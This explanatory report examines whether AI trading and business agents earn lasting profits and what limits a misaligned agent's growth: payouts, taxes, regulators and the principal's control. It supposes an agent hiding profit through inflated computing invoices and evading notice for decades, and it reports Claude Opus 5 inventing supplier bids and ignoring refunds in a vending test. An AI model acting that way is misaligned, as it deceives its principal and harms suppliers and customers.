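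The agent would also have to replace edges that disappear. Kurth and colleagues studied trend-following (buying what has recently risen and selling what has fallen) in about 100 futures markets. For the fastest version they tested, the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) fell from 0.84 in 1995–2009 to 0.12 in 2009–2025.

Too much money in the strategy explains little of the flat returns after 2009. Trend-following funds account for roughly 1% of trading in these markets, and Kurth and colleagues estimate that their price impact lowers the ratio by about 0.1. Returns stayed flat even in a simulation with no trading costs or delays. Kurth and colleagues suspect that high-frequency firms, which replaced more patient market makers, withdraw their offers when they see predictable orders coming. Small accounts would have lost this edge too.

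Long-term investments have far more capacity because the buyer pays the price impact only once. The 0.67% cost of the $111 million order takes most of the profit from a one-day trade with a 1% edge. For someone who holds the shares for ten years, it comes to less than 0.07% a year.

As with a position limit, the surplus profit can still earn the market return. If Medallion's owners had put $6.3 billion a year into an index fund returning 7%, they would have had about $260 billion after 20 years, before fees and tax. That is a tiny fraction of $180 trillion, but 26 times the size of the fund. According to The Economist, Simons's fortune had reached $21 billion by 2019, about twice what Medallion could hold.

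But wealth that earns only the market return grows about as fast as everyone else's investments. Its share of the market grows only slowly, as its owner reinvests dividends that other owners spend.

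## Who can take or stop the profit

Medallion stayed near $10 billion because its owners took the profit out every year. The owner of any account can do the same, and tax authorities, courts and regulators have their own claims on the profit. How far these powers extend depends on who owns, controls and benefits from the money.

Owning money means having legal title to it, controlling it means deciding what happens to it, and benefiting from it means receiving what it earns or buys. An investor who trades for themselves does all three. In a pension trust, the trustees hold title to the assets, a hired manager decides what to buy, and the pensioners receive the income.

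An AI agent that trades through a brokerage account controls the money but does not own it. Brokers open accounts only for people and legal entities whose identity they have checked, and the profit belongs to the account holder even if the agent placed the trades. However, if the agent is allowed to pay for computing or data from the account, a profitable year gives it more to spend.

The account holder, who is the agent's principal, can withdraw the profit, cap the balance, change the agent's instructions, cut off its access or close the account. None of this requires the agent's consent. The main obstacles are outstanding loans and assets that are hard to sell, such as Situational Awareness's Anthropic shares. Cryptocurrency is riskier for the owner because anyone with the private key, the secret number that authorises payments, can move the money. If the owner leaves the only copy with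 an agent, the owner can't get to the money despite legally owning it.

Shareholders in a business have less direct power, since the directors decide whether to pay a dividend. Courts occasionally overrule the directors. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court made the Ford Motor Company pay a special dividend of about $19 million after two minority shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued, but it let Henry Ford go ahead with the expansion that the retained profit was meant to fund.

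### Payout rules

If the owner withdraws a fraction p of the equity each year, spread evenly over the year, the account grows at g − p. The table shows this for the strong account described earlier, which starts with $10,000 and grows at 41% with 2x leverage.

| Yearly payout | Growth rate | Years to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 28 |
| 10% of equity | 31% | 37 |
| 20% of equity | 21% | 55 |
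| 30% of equity | 11% | 105 |
| 41% of equity | 0% | typical account stays at $10,000 |
| Everything above $10 million | 41% up to $10 million, then 0% | never |

A payout smaller than the growth rate slows an account's growth without stopping it. With a 41% payout, the typical balance stays the same, though a long run of luck could still raise an account to any level. With a 50% payout, the typical account shrinks, and the chance of it ever doubling is about 4%.

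Only the last rule actually caps the account. The account reaches $10 million after about 17 years. If the owner then withdraws the excess at the end of each year, they take out about $5.1 million in a typical year. After another 20 years, the owner has withdrawn roughly $100 million and the account still holds $10 million. Without the rule, the formula would put the account at $36 billion by then, if the market had room for that much.

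The rule also limits borrowing. At 2x leverage, an account that never keeps more than $10 million can't begin a year with a position above $20 million. The leverage limit is still a multiple of equity, but it now works as a dollar limit because equity has stopped growing.

If withdrawals are yearly, the balance can reach $15 million or more between them, so an automatic daily transfer limits it more tightly. The rule must also cover every account the agent runs. If the owner moves the withdrawn money into a second account run by the same agent, the total under the agent's control keeps growing.

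### Taxes

A tax on gains takes a share of each year's profit and leaves the rest to compound. The strong account gains about 51% in a typical year at 2x leverage. The top US federal rate on investments held for a year or less is 40.8%, which would reduce that gain to 30%. If the account gained the same percentage every year, the tax would increase the time it needs to reach $1 billion from 28 years to 44. Even a 90% tax would leave a gain of about 5% a year, and the account would reach $1 billion in about 233 years.

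Investors who hold their investments pay less tax and pay it later, because the US taxes most gains only on sale, and at no more than 23.8% after a year. An owner who sold everything at $1 billion and paid that rate on the gain would have about $762 million left. An account growing at 41% would return to $1 billion in eight months.

Companies pay tax on profit whether or not they distribute it. The firm in the earlier example earned 18% on its equity, and its $10 million grew to $52 million in ten years. The 21% US corporate tax would cut the return to 14.2% and the final figure to about $38 million. The US also has a 20% penalty tax on profit that a company keeps so that its shareholders avoid income tax, but a company with real plans to expand can keep its profit without owing the penalty.

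A yearly wealth tax has the same effect as a payout. Norway's takes about 1% from the richest, which would lower the strong account's growth from 41% to about 40%. A wealth tax could set a ceiling if its rate rose with wealth until it exceeded the growth rate, but for this account the top rate would have to exceed 41% a year.

### Jane Street in India

Regulators and courts can confiscate unlawful profit (disgorgement) and ban the trader from the market. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) used both powers, at least provisionally, against Jane Street, an American firm that trades its own money in 45 countries.

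SEBI began investigating Jane Street after reading press reports of a 2024 lawsuit in which the firm accused a rival, Millennium, of using a secret strategy for trading Indian options. National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) describes what followed. The exchange examined the trades and, in February 2025, warned the firm to avoid very large options positions. SEBI alleges that Jane Street was still running them in May. On 3 July, SEBI issued an interim order against four of the group's companies, which it treated as a single trader. It had first identified them partly by the email domain on their account applications.

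The case concerns the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank stocks, on days when options on the index expired. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) recounts allegations that Jane Street bought the bank shares and their futures heavily in the morning, often above the last traded price, and pushed the index up. In several stocks it frequently accounted for more than 20% of all trading. At the same time it built a much larger options position that would pay off if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, the index dropped, and the options gained value.

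Price impact normally limits a trader's profit, but in the scheme SEBI describes it produces the profit. Suppose a trader buys $500 million of shares, which lifts the index by 1%, and holds options that gain $40 million if the index falls back. Selling the shares at the lower price might lose $5 million, leaving a profit of $35 million. The scheme requires an options market far larger than the market for the shares. By SEBI's measure, trading in Bank Nifty options on 17 January 2024 was worth 353 times the trading in the underlying shares.

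Between January 2023 and March 2025, Jane Street made about $4.3 billion in India, according to Fortune (2025). By the order's breakdown, the firm gained about $5.1 billion on index options, made a small profit on stock options, and lost about $0.9 billion on shares and futures. That pattern fits the allegation, but a firm hedging its options with shares and futures could show a similar one.

SEBI called only ₹4,843 crore (about $554 million) of this unlawful, or 13% of the total. SEBI wrote in its order that "trading profits by themselves are certainly not an indication of any illegality". It used profits to choose which days to examine and based its findings on the trades.

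SEBI ordered the firm to place the $554 million in escrow, an account it could not draw on, and barred it from Indian markets. Jane Street made the deposit on 14 July but reserved its right to challenge the order. A week later, SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed that the 18-day trading ban ended once the escrow account was funded, though the firm still had to refrain from manipulative trading.

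Jane Street disputed SEBI's findings from the start (Moneylife, *Jane Street Accused of Massively Rigging India's Derivatives Market*, 2025). It appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that earlier examinations had cleared it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). In its order, SEBI had already rejected the explanation that the trades were normal hedging or arbitrage (profiting from a gap between two related prices).

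Much of the appeal has been about documents. Jane Street wants the exchange's order logs, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that it had handed over everything it relied on, and that the other traders' identities were irrelevant because it had not alleged collusion. SEBI also accuses the firm of stalling, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that both sides submitted written responses on 21 October 2026 and the tribunal reserved its order on the records. SEBI was still investigating more than 15 months after the interim order, and the tribunal had not ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

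### What the case cost Jane Street

Jane Street's growth looks much like the strong account's. Its members' equity, the owners' stake in the firm, rose from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $29.9 billion in 2024, according to Global Trading's *Jane Street took 10% of of US equity market in 2024*. That is about 51% a year, the same rate as the hypothetical account with 2x leverage.

Most of Jane Street's capital, which press reports in 2026 put at roughly $45 billion, came from retained profit. Sen, reporting for Reuters in May 2026, says the firm had never taken outside capital, and The DESK's *Jane Street issues US$1.35 billion bond* describes its debt as small compared with its retained earnings. The firm retained this much even though it paid staff $9.38 billion for 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026).

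Jane Street's borrowing can grow with that capital. Outlook Business' *Jane Street plans to repay its $5.5 billion floating-rate loan early* cites the rating agency Fitch, which put the firm's leverage at 6.2x in early 2026 and would lower its credit rating at 10x. Fitch's threshold is somewhat like a proportional cap, but crossing it would make borrowing more expensive, not illegal. In August the firm issued $14.6 billion of new bonds, mostly to replace older debt and partly for trading capital.

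The $554 million in escrow was less than 2% of Jane Street's equity at the end of 2024. Sen reports that the firm made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, partly from stakes in AI companies. At that pace, it earns $554 million in about five days. A lasting ban in India would have cost more, because the firm had been making around $160 million a month there and would have lost more than the escrowed amount within four months. It could still have traded in the other countries where it operates.

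Jane Street has lost far more in markets than to SEBI. In July 2026 it lost about $15 billion, its first losing month in about a decade (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness. By mid-August, the firm had still earned more than $40 billion in net trading revenue for the year, more than in all of 2025.

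### What size alone triggers

Large traders attract official attention even if they break no rules. In the US, a manager who controls at least $100 million of listed shares must report them every quarter on Form 13F. The early figures for Situational Awareness come from these reports. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must file a Schedule 13D within five business days, or a shorter form if they don't seek influence over the company. Very active traders must also register with the SEC under the large-trader rule described earlier.

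These rules apply to people who control shares as well as those who own them. Form 13F applies to whoever has discretion over the investments, and the 5% test counts shares that a person has the power to vote or sell. If an AI agent chose the shares, the person or firm behind it would have to report. None of the filings requires anyone to sell.

US competition authorities can sue to block a company from buying another if the deal would harm competition. In 2026, deals worth more than about $134 million generally require advance notice to the authorities and a waiting period, usually 30 days. A firm that grows by reinvesting its own profit, without acquiring other companies, doesn't have to give this notice. American law allows even a monopoly if the firm won it with a better product.

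US banking law makes the same distinction. A bank generally may not buy a bank in another state if the purchase would give it more than 10% of the country's deposits, but it may pass 10% by attracting customers.

Regulators have occasionally capped a firm's total size. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its risk management. This fixed cap on the whole firm lasted until June 2025. Wells Fargo kept making profits, but it had to hold down its assets, and it returned billions of dollars to shareholders. The Federal Reserve could impose the cap because it supervises the bank closely and had found serious failings. No such supervisor monitors the total wealth of an ordinary trader or software company.

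### Whether an AI system may own property

Under current US law an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't hold title to an account, a house or a company. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts, and from serving as company directors or managers.

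These measures determine who owns the assets. They don't limit how much an AI system may manage for a human or corporate owner, and neither does the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems mainly by their uses and capabilities. An agent that manages $10 billion for a client would own no more than one that manages $10,000 under any of these rules.

A ban on ownership could also miss an agent that controls a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a person could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and leave it without any human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for about 90 days. A human owner could more simply sign whatever the agent proposes, which would require nothing new in law.

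### Whether the owner will act

The owner's power to withdraw profit is the broadest of these limits because it requires no violation and no court. But the faster an account grows, the more a withdrawal costs the owner. At the formula's growth rate, an owner who takes $1 million out of the strong account gives up about $7.8 million five years later.

Medallion's owners probably gave up very little by taking their profit out, since the fund seems to have reached its capacity. Owners are therefore likely to cap an account's size when the market already limits it, and to put off a cap while the account can still grow. An owner who wants the cap to hold in good years could set it in advance and have a trustee enforce it, so that lifting it requires the trustee's agreement.

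A rule that pays out everything above $10 million also depends on honest accounts, because the owner can't withdraw money they don't know about. If an agent trades through a broker, the owner can check the broker's own statements directly. But an agent running a business may keep the books, choose the suppliers and approve the invoices. If it paid $3 million for computing worth $1 million, the accounts would show $2 million less profit, and the owner wouldn't know to withdraw that money.

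An auditor could catch this by comparing the invoices with market prices and the books with the bank's records. SEBI had a similar advantage over Jane Street because it took the firm's profit figures from the exchange, which had recorded the trades itself.

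## Whether AI agents earn steady profits

An owner can withdraw only the profit an agent makes, and an account compounds only while the agent's edge lasts. In public tests up to December 2026, agents built on general language models such as ChatGPT and Claude made money in simulations and in at least one very simple business. None showed a lasting edge in a real market, and most that traded or ran shops with real money lost some of it.

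Three companies ran most of the tests. nof1 holds trading contests between AI models, DX Research Group (DXRG) runs platforms where customers set up their own trading agents, and Andon Labs puts agents in charge of real and simulated businesses.

| Test | When and how long | AI models | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Late 2025, just over two weeks | Six, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Real, $10,000 each | Four of six lost money |
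| Alpha Arena, four later contests | Late 2025 | Eight entries per contest | Real | 6 of 32 results profitable |
| DX Terminal Pro | February–March 2026, 21 days | Qwen3-235B | Real, 3,505 customer accounts | 16.2% of accounts profitable |
| DXRG's Hyperliquid agents | From June 2026, 69 days of data | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus | Mostly simulated, $10,000 each | Lost money overall |
| Project Vend, phase two | Second half of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 | Real | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
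| Vending-Bench 2 | One simulated year | Best result: GPT-6 Astra | Simulated, $500 | Average final balance $15,515 |
| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Real, $100,000 | $60,000 left by September |
| Stockholm café | Since April 2026 | Google Gemini | Real, $21,000 | Still unprofitable in November |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | From 30 November 2026, 77 hours | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | Real, $1,000 for each of 15 businesses | All 15 lost money |

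### Alpha Arena

nof1 gave six models identical prompts and let them trade cryptocurrencies on the Hyperliquid exchange. The company's account of the contest, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, explains that it used real money because simulated trading can't reproduce every difficulty of carrying out an order.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, and GPT-5, in last place, with $4,126. Together, the six models lost about 30% of their $60,000. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* also reports profits for only Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, but gives somewhat different losses for the other four.

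According to Benzinga, nof1 found that trading costs dominated the early results, because the models traded too often and fees used up their small gains. Gemini made 238 trades. But Claude made only 38 and still lost more than 30% of its money, so fees can't explain all the losses.

The later contests used US technology stocks, and the models lost about a third of the money overall. If each of the 32 results had been an independent coin toss, six or fewer would be profitable about once in 3,700 tries. But the results were not independent, because the entries traded the same kind of shares and many probably made similar bets.

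Two weeks is also too short to measure skill. Even for the strong account described earlier, the average gain after two weeks would be only about 0.4 standard errors above zero. Qwen's 22% profit is therefore little evidence that it could do the same again. The big losses are more informative, because an account that loses 60% in two weeks was taking too much risk whether or not it had an edge.

Most professional investors also fail to beat the market. *Beating the market is hard, even for AI* (Tang, 2025) cites data showing that roughly 86% of actively managed US large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 over ten years. But a fund that trails the index can still grow, and an agent could expect something like the earlier example's modest edge just by holding an index fund. The contests tested whether models could do better than that by trading, and most did much worse.

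### Two fleets of trading agents

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) provide the largest record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work at DXRG and studied the company's own agents.

On DX Terminal Pro, AI agents used cryptocurrency deposited by customers to trade 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them. The median account got back 49% of its deposit, but customers as a group withdrew 92% of what they had put in, so larger accounts probably kept a larger share of their money.

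This market was a harsh test. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so buying a token and selling it again cost about 4.6%. The platform also periodically eliminated the weakest token. The agents crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts, all running on the same model, bought the same token within an hour.

The second platform let agents trade perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, on Hyperliquid. Barton and colleagues compared these agents with human retail traders on the same exchange in August 2026. Over four days, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the humans on 50%. Over a week, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts. The four-day comparison includes only 353 trades by agents, and the human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders.

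The evidence is stronger over the longer period from 8 June to 26 July, when the agents lost $217,000 after fees. They would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so their choices of trade lost money too. Real accounts would probably have done worse, because the simulation filled every order at the current price with no price impact and left out the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other. It also let losing positions stay open longer than the real exchange would have.

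### How the agents sized their bets

The growth-optimal leverage, m/s², falls steeply as volatility rises. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by market volatility over the previous 24 hours. Volatility in the highest group was 5.7 times that in the lowest. If the edge were the same in both, the growth-optimal position in the highest group would be about 1/32 the size of that in the lowest.

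The agents ignored volatility when they chose leverage, and the median was 5x in all six groups. This leverage is relative to the margin set aside for each position, so losing one position did not wipe out the account. Relative to the whole account, leverage was much lower. From the calmest markets to the most volatile, the median position size rose from $3,500 to $5,000, when it should have fallen. The median loss on a position rose from 0.1% to 1%, and the share of positions that the exchange's rules forced to close rose from 0.7% to 4.3%.

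Customers' settings explain much of this. Each customer chose a risk level from one to five, and agents at higher levels used more leverage. Agents that followed recent price movements and had the highest setting for trading frequency held only about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the 205 forced closures.

DXRG tried to make the agents more careful by telling them to calculate how far the price could move before a forced closure. The agents that stated the figure still chose the same position sizes as before, and 5.8% of their positions ended in forced closure, compared with 1.2% for agents that did not state it. Barton and colleagues conclude that limits on risk should be built into the system that places the orders. They estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, but none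 of the 16 exit rules they tested would have made the agents profitable.

The agents often had a profit and lost it. About 43% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point in the first day, and almost half of those still closed at a loss.

If some agents have a lasting edge, the same ones should succeed repeatedly. Barton and colleagues ranked the agents in two consecutive periods and found a correlation of 0.02 between the rankings. A customer who picked the best agents from the first period would have done no better in the second than one who picked at random.

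To test whether a stronger model would trade better, DXRG replayed 416 recorded situations to three models in June 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. All three performed about equally, and their choices were no better than chance. Fable 5 was more consistent when given the same situation again, but the replay cost $204 with Fable 5 and $8 with Qwen3.7-plus. The replay covered only seven days of market data and predates the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were offering by December.

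### Why some benchmarks look better

Other benchmarks have reported better trading results, including Agent Market Arena, LiveTradeBench and a 2026 Tsinghua University study of Chinese stocks. A good benchmark result may still come from luck, knowledge of past prices or costs the test leaves out.

Luck matters more when many models compete. LiveTradeBench ran 21 models for 50 trading days. In that time, a portfolio with 20% yearly volatility and no skill typically gains or loses about 9%. If 21 such portfolios moved independently, the best would gain about 17% on average. Models that hold similar shares have more similar returns, but a rising market can then put nearly all of them in profit at once.

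Tests on past prices can also overstate an agent's skill. Text from 2025 may show which companies did well in 2024, so a model trained on it can use that information to pick winners in a test on 2024 prices. Live tests avoid this problem because the training text can't include future prices.

Small costs can decide whether a strategy makes money. DXRG's comparisons used a fee of 0.055% each way, so an agent would pay 0.11% to open and close a position. A strategy that earns 0.1% per trade before fees would lose money at that rate, even though it would look profitable in a test that ignored fees.

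### Good forecasters and poor traders

AI has done much better at forecasting events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

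Accurate forecasts don't automatically earn a profit. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. If the true probability is 60%, even a perfect forecaster can't expect to make money by buying it. A trader can expect to profit only if the price is wrong by more than the cost of trading. A forecasting contest, by contrast, rewards an accurate answer even if everyone else already knows it.

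The forecasting questions also cover much longer periods than most of the trades. DXRG's Hyperliquid agents typically held a position for about two hours. Positions held for a day or more had a median return of 0.23%, while those closed within an hour lost 0.15%. Agents closing losing trades early may partly explain the difference, but it also fits the idea that language models are better suited to slower decisions. The forecasting results give good reason to expect better AI traders, especially in markets where few people have studied the question.

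### Specialised trading algorithms

Computers have earned trading profits for decades, as Medallion's record shows. To earn them, researchers look for a small pattern in years of market data, measure what it costs to trade, and write a program that applies the same rule to many trades. DXRG's agents in these tests instead read a description of the market and chose a trade, usually with no tested rule behind it.

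A language model can help write and test specialised trading algorithms, and firms that already have good data and fast access to exchanges could profit from that. Their success would be weak evidence that a general agent could do the same with an ordinary brokerage account. The fund Situational Awareness is even weaker evidence about AI traders, because people run it with the help of AI.

### Project Vend

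In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to impose discipline. This second agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

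People still did much of the work, including delivering goods, stocking shelves and checking purchases before Claudius could make them. They also had to stop some bad decisions. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing January's onion price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic does not say who covered the shop's losses.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* ran a version in their newsroom and persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

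The original vending business seems to have improved since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson has an interest in the agents' success and gave no profit figures, but the vending business is the best example so far of an AI agent running a real business well. It also has very little capacity, since office workers buy a limited number of snacks. Petersson said at a business conference that the agents do better with simpler operations.

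### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well a model can run a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with late deliveries and complaints. It starts with $500 in simulated money and pays $2 a day for the location.

Over five runs, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with an average of $11,182. Both models predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the best AI result. The record has been rising by about $822 a month.

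GPT-6 Astra multiplied its starting money by 31, but that doesn't mean it could do so again the next year. It made about $41 a day in profit from a single machine. The score measures how well a model runs the machine and doesn't test whether it could find a profitable use for more capital.

The simulation may also reward conduct that would hurt a real business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The article says this happened in a run where models competed with each other, but Andon Labs lists the same $11,182 score for the ordinary test. Real suppliers could stop dealing with such a business, and customers could dispute the charges.

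### Shops with rent and staff

Andon Labs' founders funded Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened on 10 April 2026 and is run by Luna, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so the company would bear the loss if Luna ran out of money.

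Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that the shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. Slashdot reports that $60,000 remained in the account by September and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. The account had lost $40,000 by then. Five months' rent, $37,500, makes up most of that loss if Luna pays it, and would add to the loss if Andon Labs pays it separately. A human manager might also have struggled to cover the rent in the first few months, but the reporter who visited found an odd mix of gifts and no other customers.

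The Stockholm café has had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a $21,000 budget from Andon Labs. In its first month or so, the café sold $5,700 of food and drink and used more than $16,000 of the budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of that went to opening costs, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory of earlier orders.

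A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona was still unprofitable seven months after it opened. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the fees for using the AI model matched or exceeded what customers spent (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

### The newest models

The most recent test let the models choose their own businesses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of all 15 businesses, five for each model. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and a way to take payments. The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages and had to deliver within 24 hours.

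GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. Claude Fable 5.2 made the other 11 sales, mainly of energy reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals. It took in $698 but lost an average of $203 per business after paying for advertising. Together the businesses lost $2,742 of their $15,000 in just over three days, not counting the cost of running the models.

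Three days is a short time to start a business, and because the test had no human entrants, we don't know how many people would have made a profit under the same rules. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its ads into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its five businesses would have brought in about $1,640 in total and spent about $1,710, a loss of about $70 if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil.

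## The argument that a profitable misaligned agent would meet no ceiling

A misaligned agent is an AI system that pursues aims its principal did not intend. Suppose such an agent runs a trading account or a business and makes money. Its credit limit rises with every profit, which suggests that nothing outside the agent would stop it from growing. In steps, the argument is:

1. The agent has a lasting edge.
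2. Its profits stay under its control.
3. The edge survives growth in size.
4. Lawful profit gives no one a reason to intervene.
5. Money buys the influence the agent wants.
6. Therefore credit limits will not stop the agent.

The last step needs much less than the five premises, because a limit set as a multiple of equity rises with equity whether or not the agent has an edge. The more important claim, that nothing else will stop the agent either, does require premise 2. An agent with no edge can still earn the market return, and one whose best strategy has reached capacity can invest its profit elsewhere. But if the principal takes the profit away, the agent has nothing to compound.

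### Premise 1: a lasting edge

The best evidence for this premise comes from forecasting, where AI systems were about as accurate as professionals by 2026. A firm can also run thousands of copies of a model to study small markets that no human analyst has time for, where prices are more likely to be wrong.

The trading record is much weaker, since no public test had shown a lasting edge in a real market by December 2026. Better models may change that, but rivals can usually buy them too. If ten firms run the same model on the same data, they will find the same mispriced shares, and their orders will correct the prices. The agent needs something its rivals lack, such as private data or a stronger model than anyone else can get.

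Without an edge, the agent can still grow at the market rate, but it gains nothing on other investors who reinvest their returns.

### Premise 2: profits under the agent's control

Owners have good reason to leave profit in a fast-growing account, and an agent that runs a business can direct a lot of spending without owning anything.

The agent keeps that control only as long as the principal allows it. The principal can withdraw the money, set a fixed maximum or replace the agent without proving any wrongdoing. A misaligned agent also has to avoid suspicion for decades, because the strong account described earlier takes 28 years to turn $10,000 into $1 billion at 2x leverage. If the principal has a 5% chance each year of noticing something wrong and closing the account, the agent has a 24% chance of lasting that long.

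Premise 2 is therefore true if the agent's principal never checks or withdraws anything, and false if the principal pays out everything above a set balance. Margin rules do not affect whether it is true.

### Premise 3: an edge that survives growth

An agent that can research many industries at once should be better than a human specialist at finding a new strategy when the old one can't absorb more capital.

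But even Medallion stayed near $10 billion. To keep growing at the strong account's rate of about 51% a year, the agent would have to double its total capacity about every 20 months. Each doubling requires as much new capacity as the agent has found so far. If it can't find enough, it eventually stops gaining on other investors.

### Premise 4: no reason to intervene

Regulators mostly act on conduct. India's regulator, for example, based its findings against Jane Street on the firm's trades, not its profits. No agency tracks a private trader's total wealth.

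People do act against lawful winners. Bookmakers cut winners' betting limits, competitors copy their products, and banks may refuse to lend to them, as Barclays did to Situational Awareness. Large profits can also draw a regulator's attention, and legislators can change the law.

The premise is roughly right about regulators under present law, but wrong about principals, lenders and competitors. A lender can slow an agent by refusing to lend, but the agent can still grow on retained profit. The agent's principal can intervene and end that growth.

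### Premise 5: money buys influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies can use economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and that favourable policy then brings them more economic power. An agent with a large budget could benefit from the same cycle. Shares also carry votes, and a big employer or customer has influence over the people who depend on it.

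Regulators can stop even a very wealthy trader. Jane Street had about $30 billion of equity at the end of 2024, and India barred it from the country's securities markets the following July. An AI agent also can't own anything, so a person or company has to be the legal buyer of anything it tries to acquire.

The influence that money buys also depends on how much other people have. A bidder with $100 million beats one with $10 million and loses to one with $1 billion. If all three become ten times richer, the order stays the same. An agent that wants influence therefore has to grow its wealth faster than its rivals do, which is much harder than growing it without limit.

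### How long it takes to catch up

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine an employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund who goes rogue with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of what the fund has. They write that the employee would need 13 years to catch up if the $100 million grew at twice the fund's yearly growth rate.

The time to close a gap is

time = ln(wealth ratio) / difference in log growth rates,

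where the log growth rate of an account that grows by x a year is ln(1 + x). The 13 years assume that the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year, since ln(10,000) / ln(2) is 13.3.

Earning twice the fund's percentage return is not enough to double the employee's wealth relative to the fund's each year. If the fund earns x and the employee earns 2x, the ratio of their wealth to the fund's grows by a factor of (1 + 2x)/(1 + x), which is always less than two. To double that ratio every year for 13 years against a fund that grows at 5% a year, the employee would need to earn 110% a year. Even Medallion averaged only 63.3% a year before fees.

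A commenter on the post, Hoagy, made a similar objection using the example of an employee earning 10% and a fund earning 5%. Hoagy calculated that the employee would take 189 years to match the fund, dividing ln(10,000) by ln(1.05). The exact formula divides by ln(1.10) − ln(1.05) and gives about 198 years. Each side would then have about $16 quadrillion, more than 500 times the current yearly output of the US economy.

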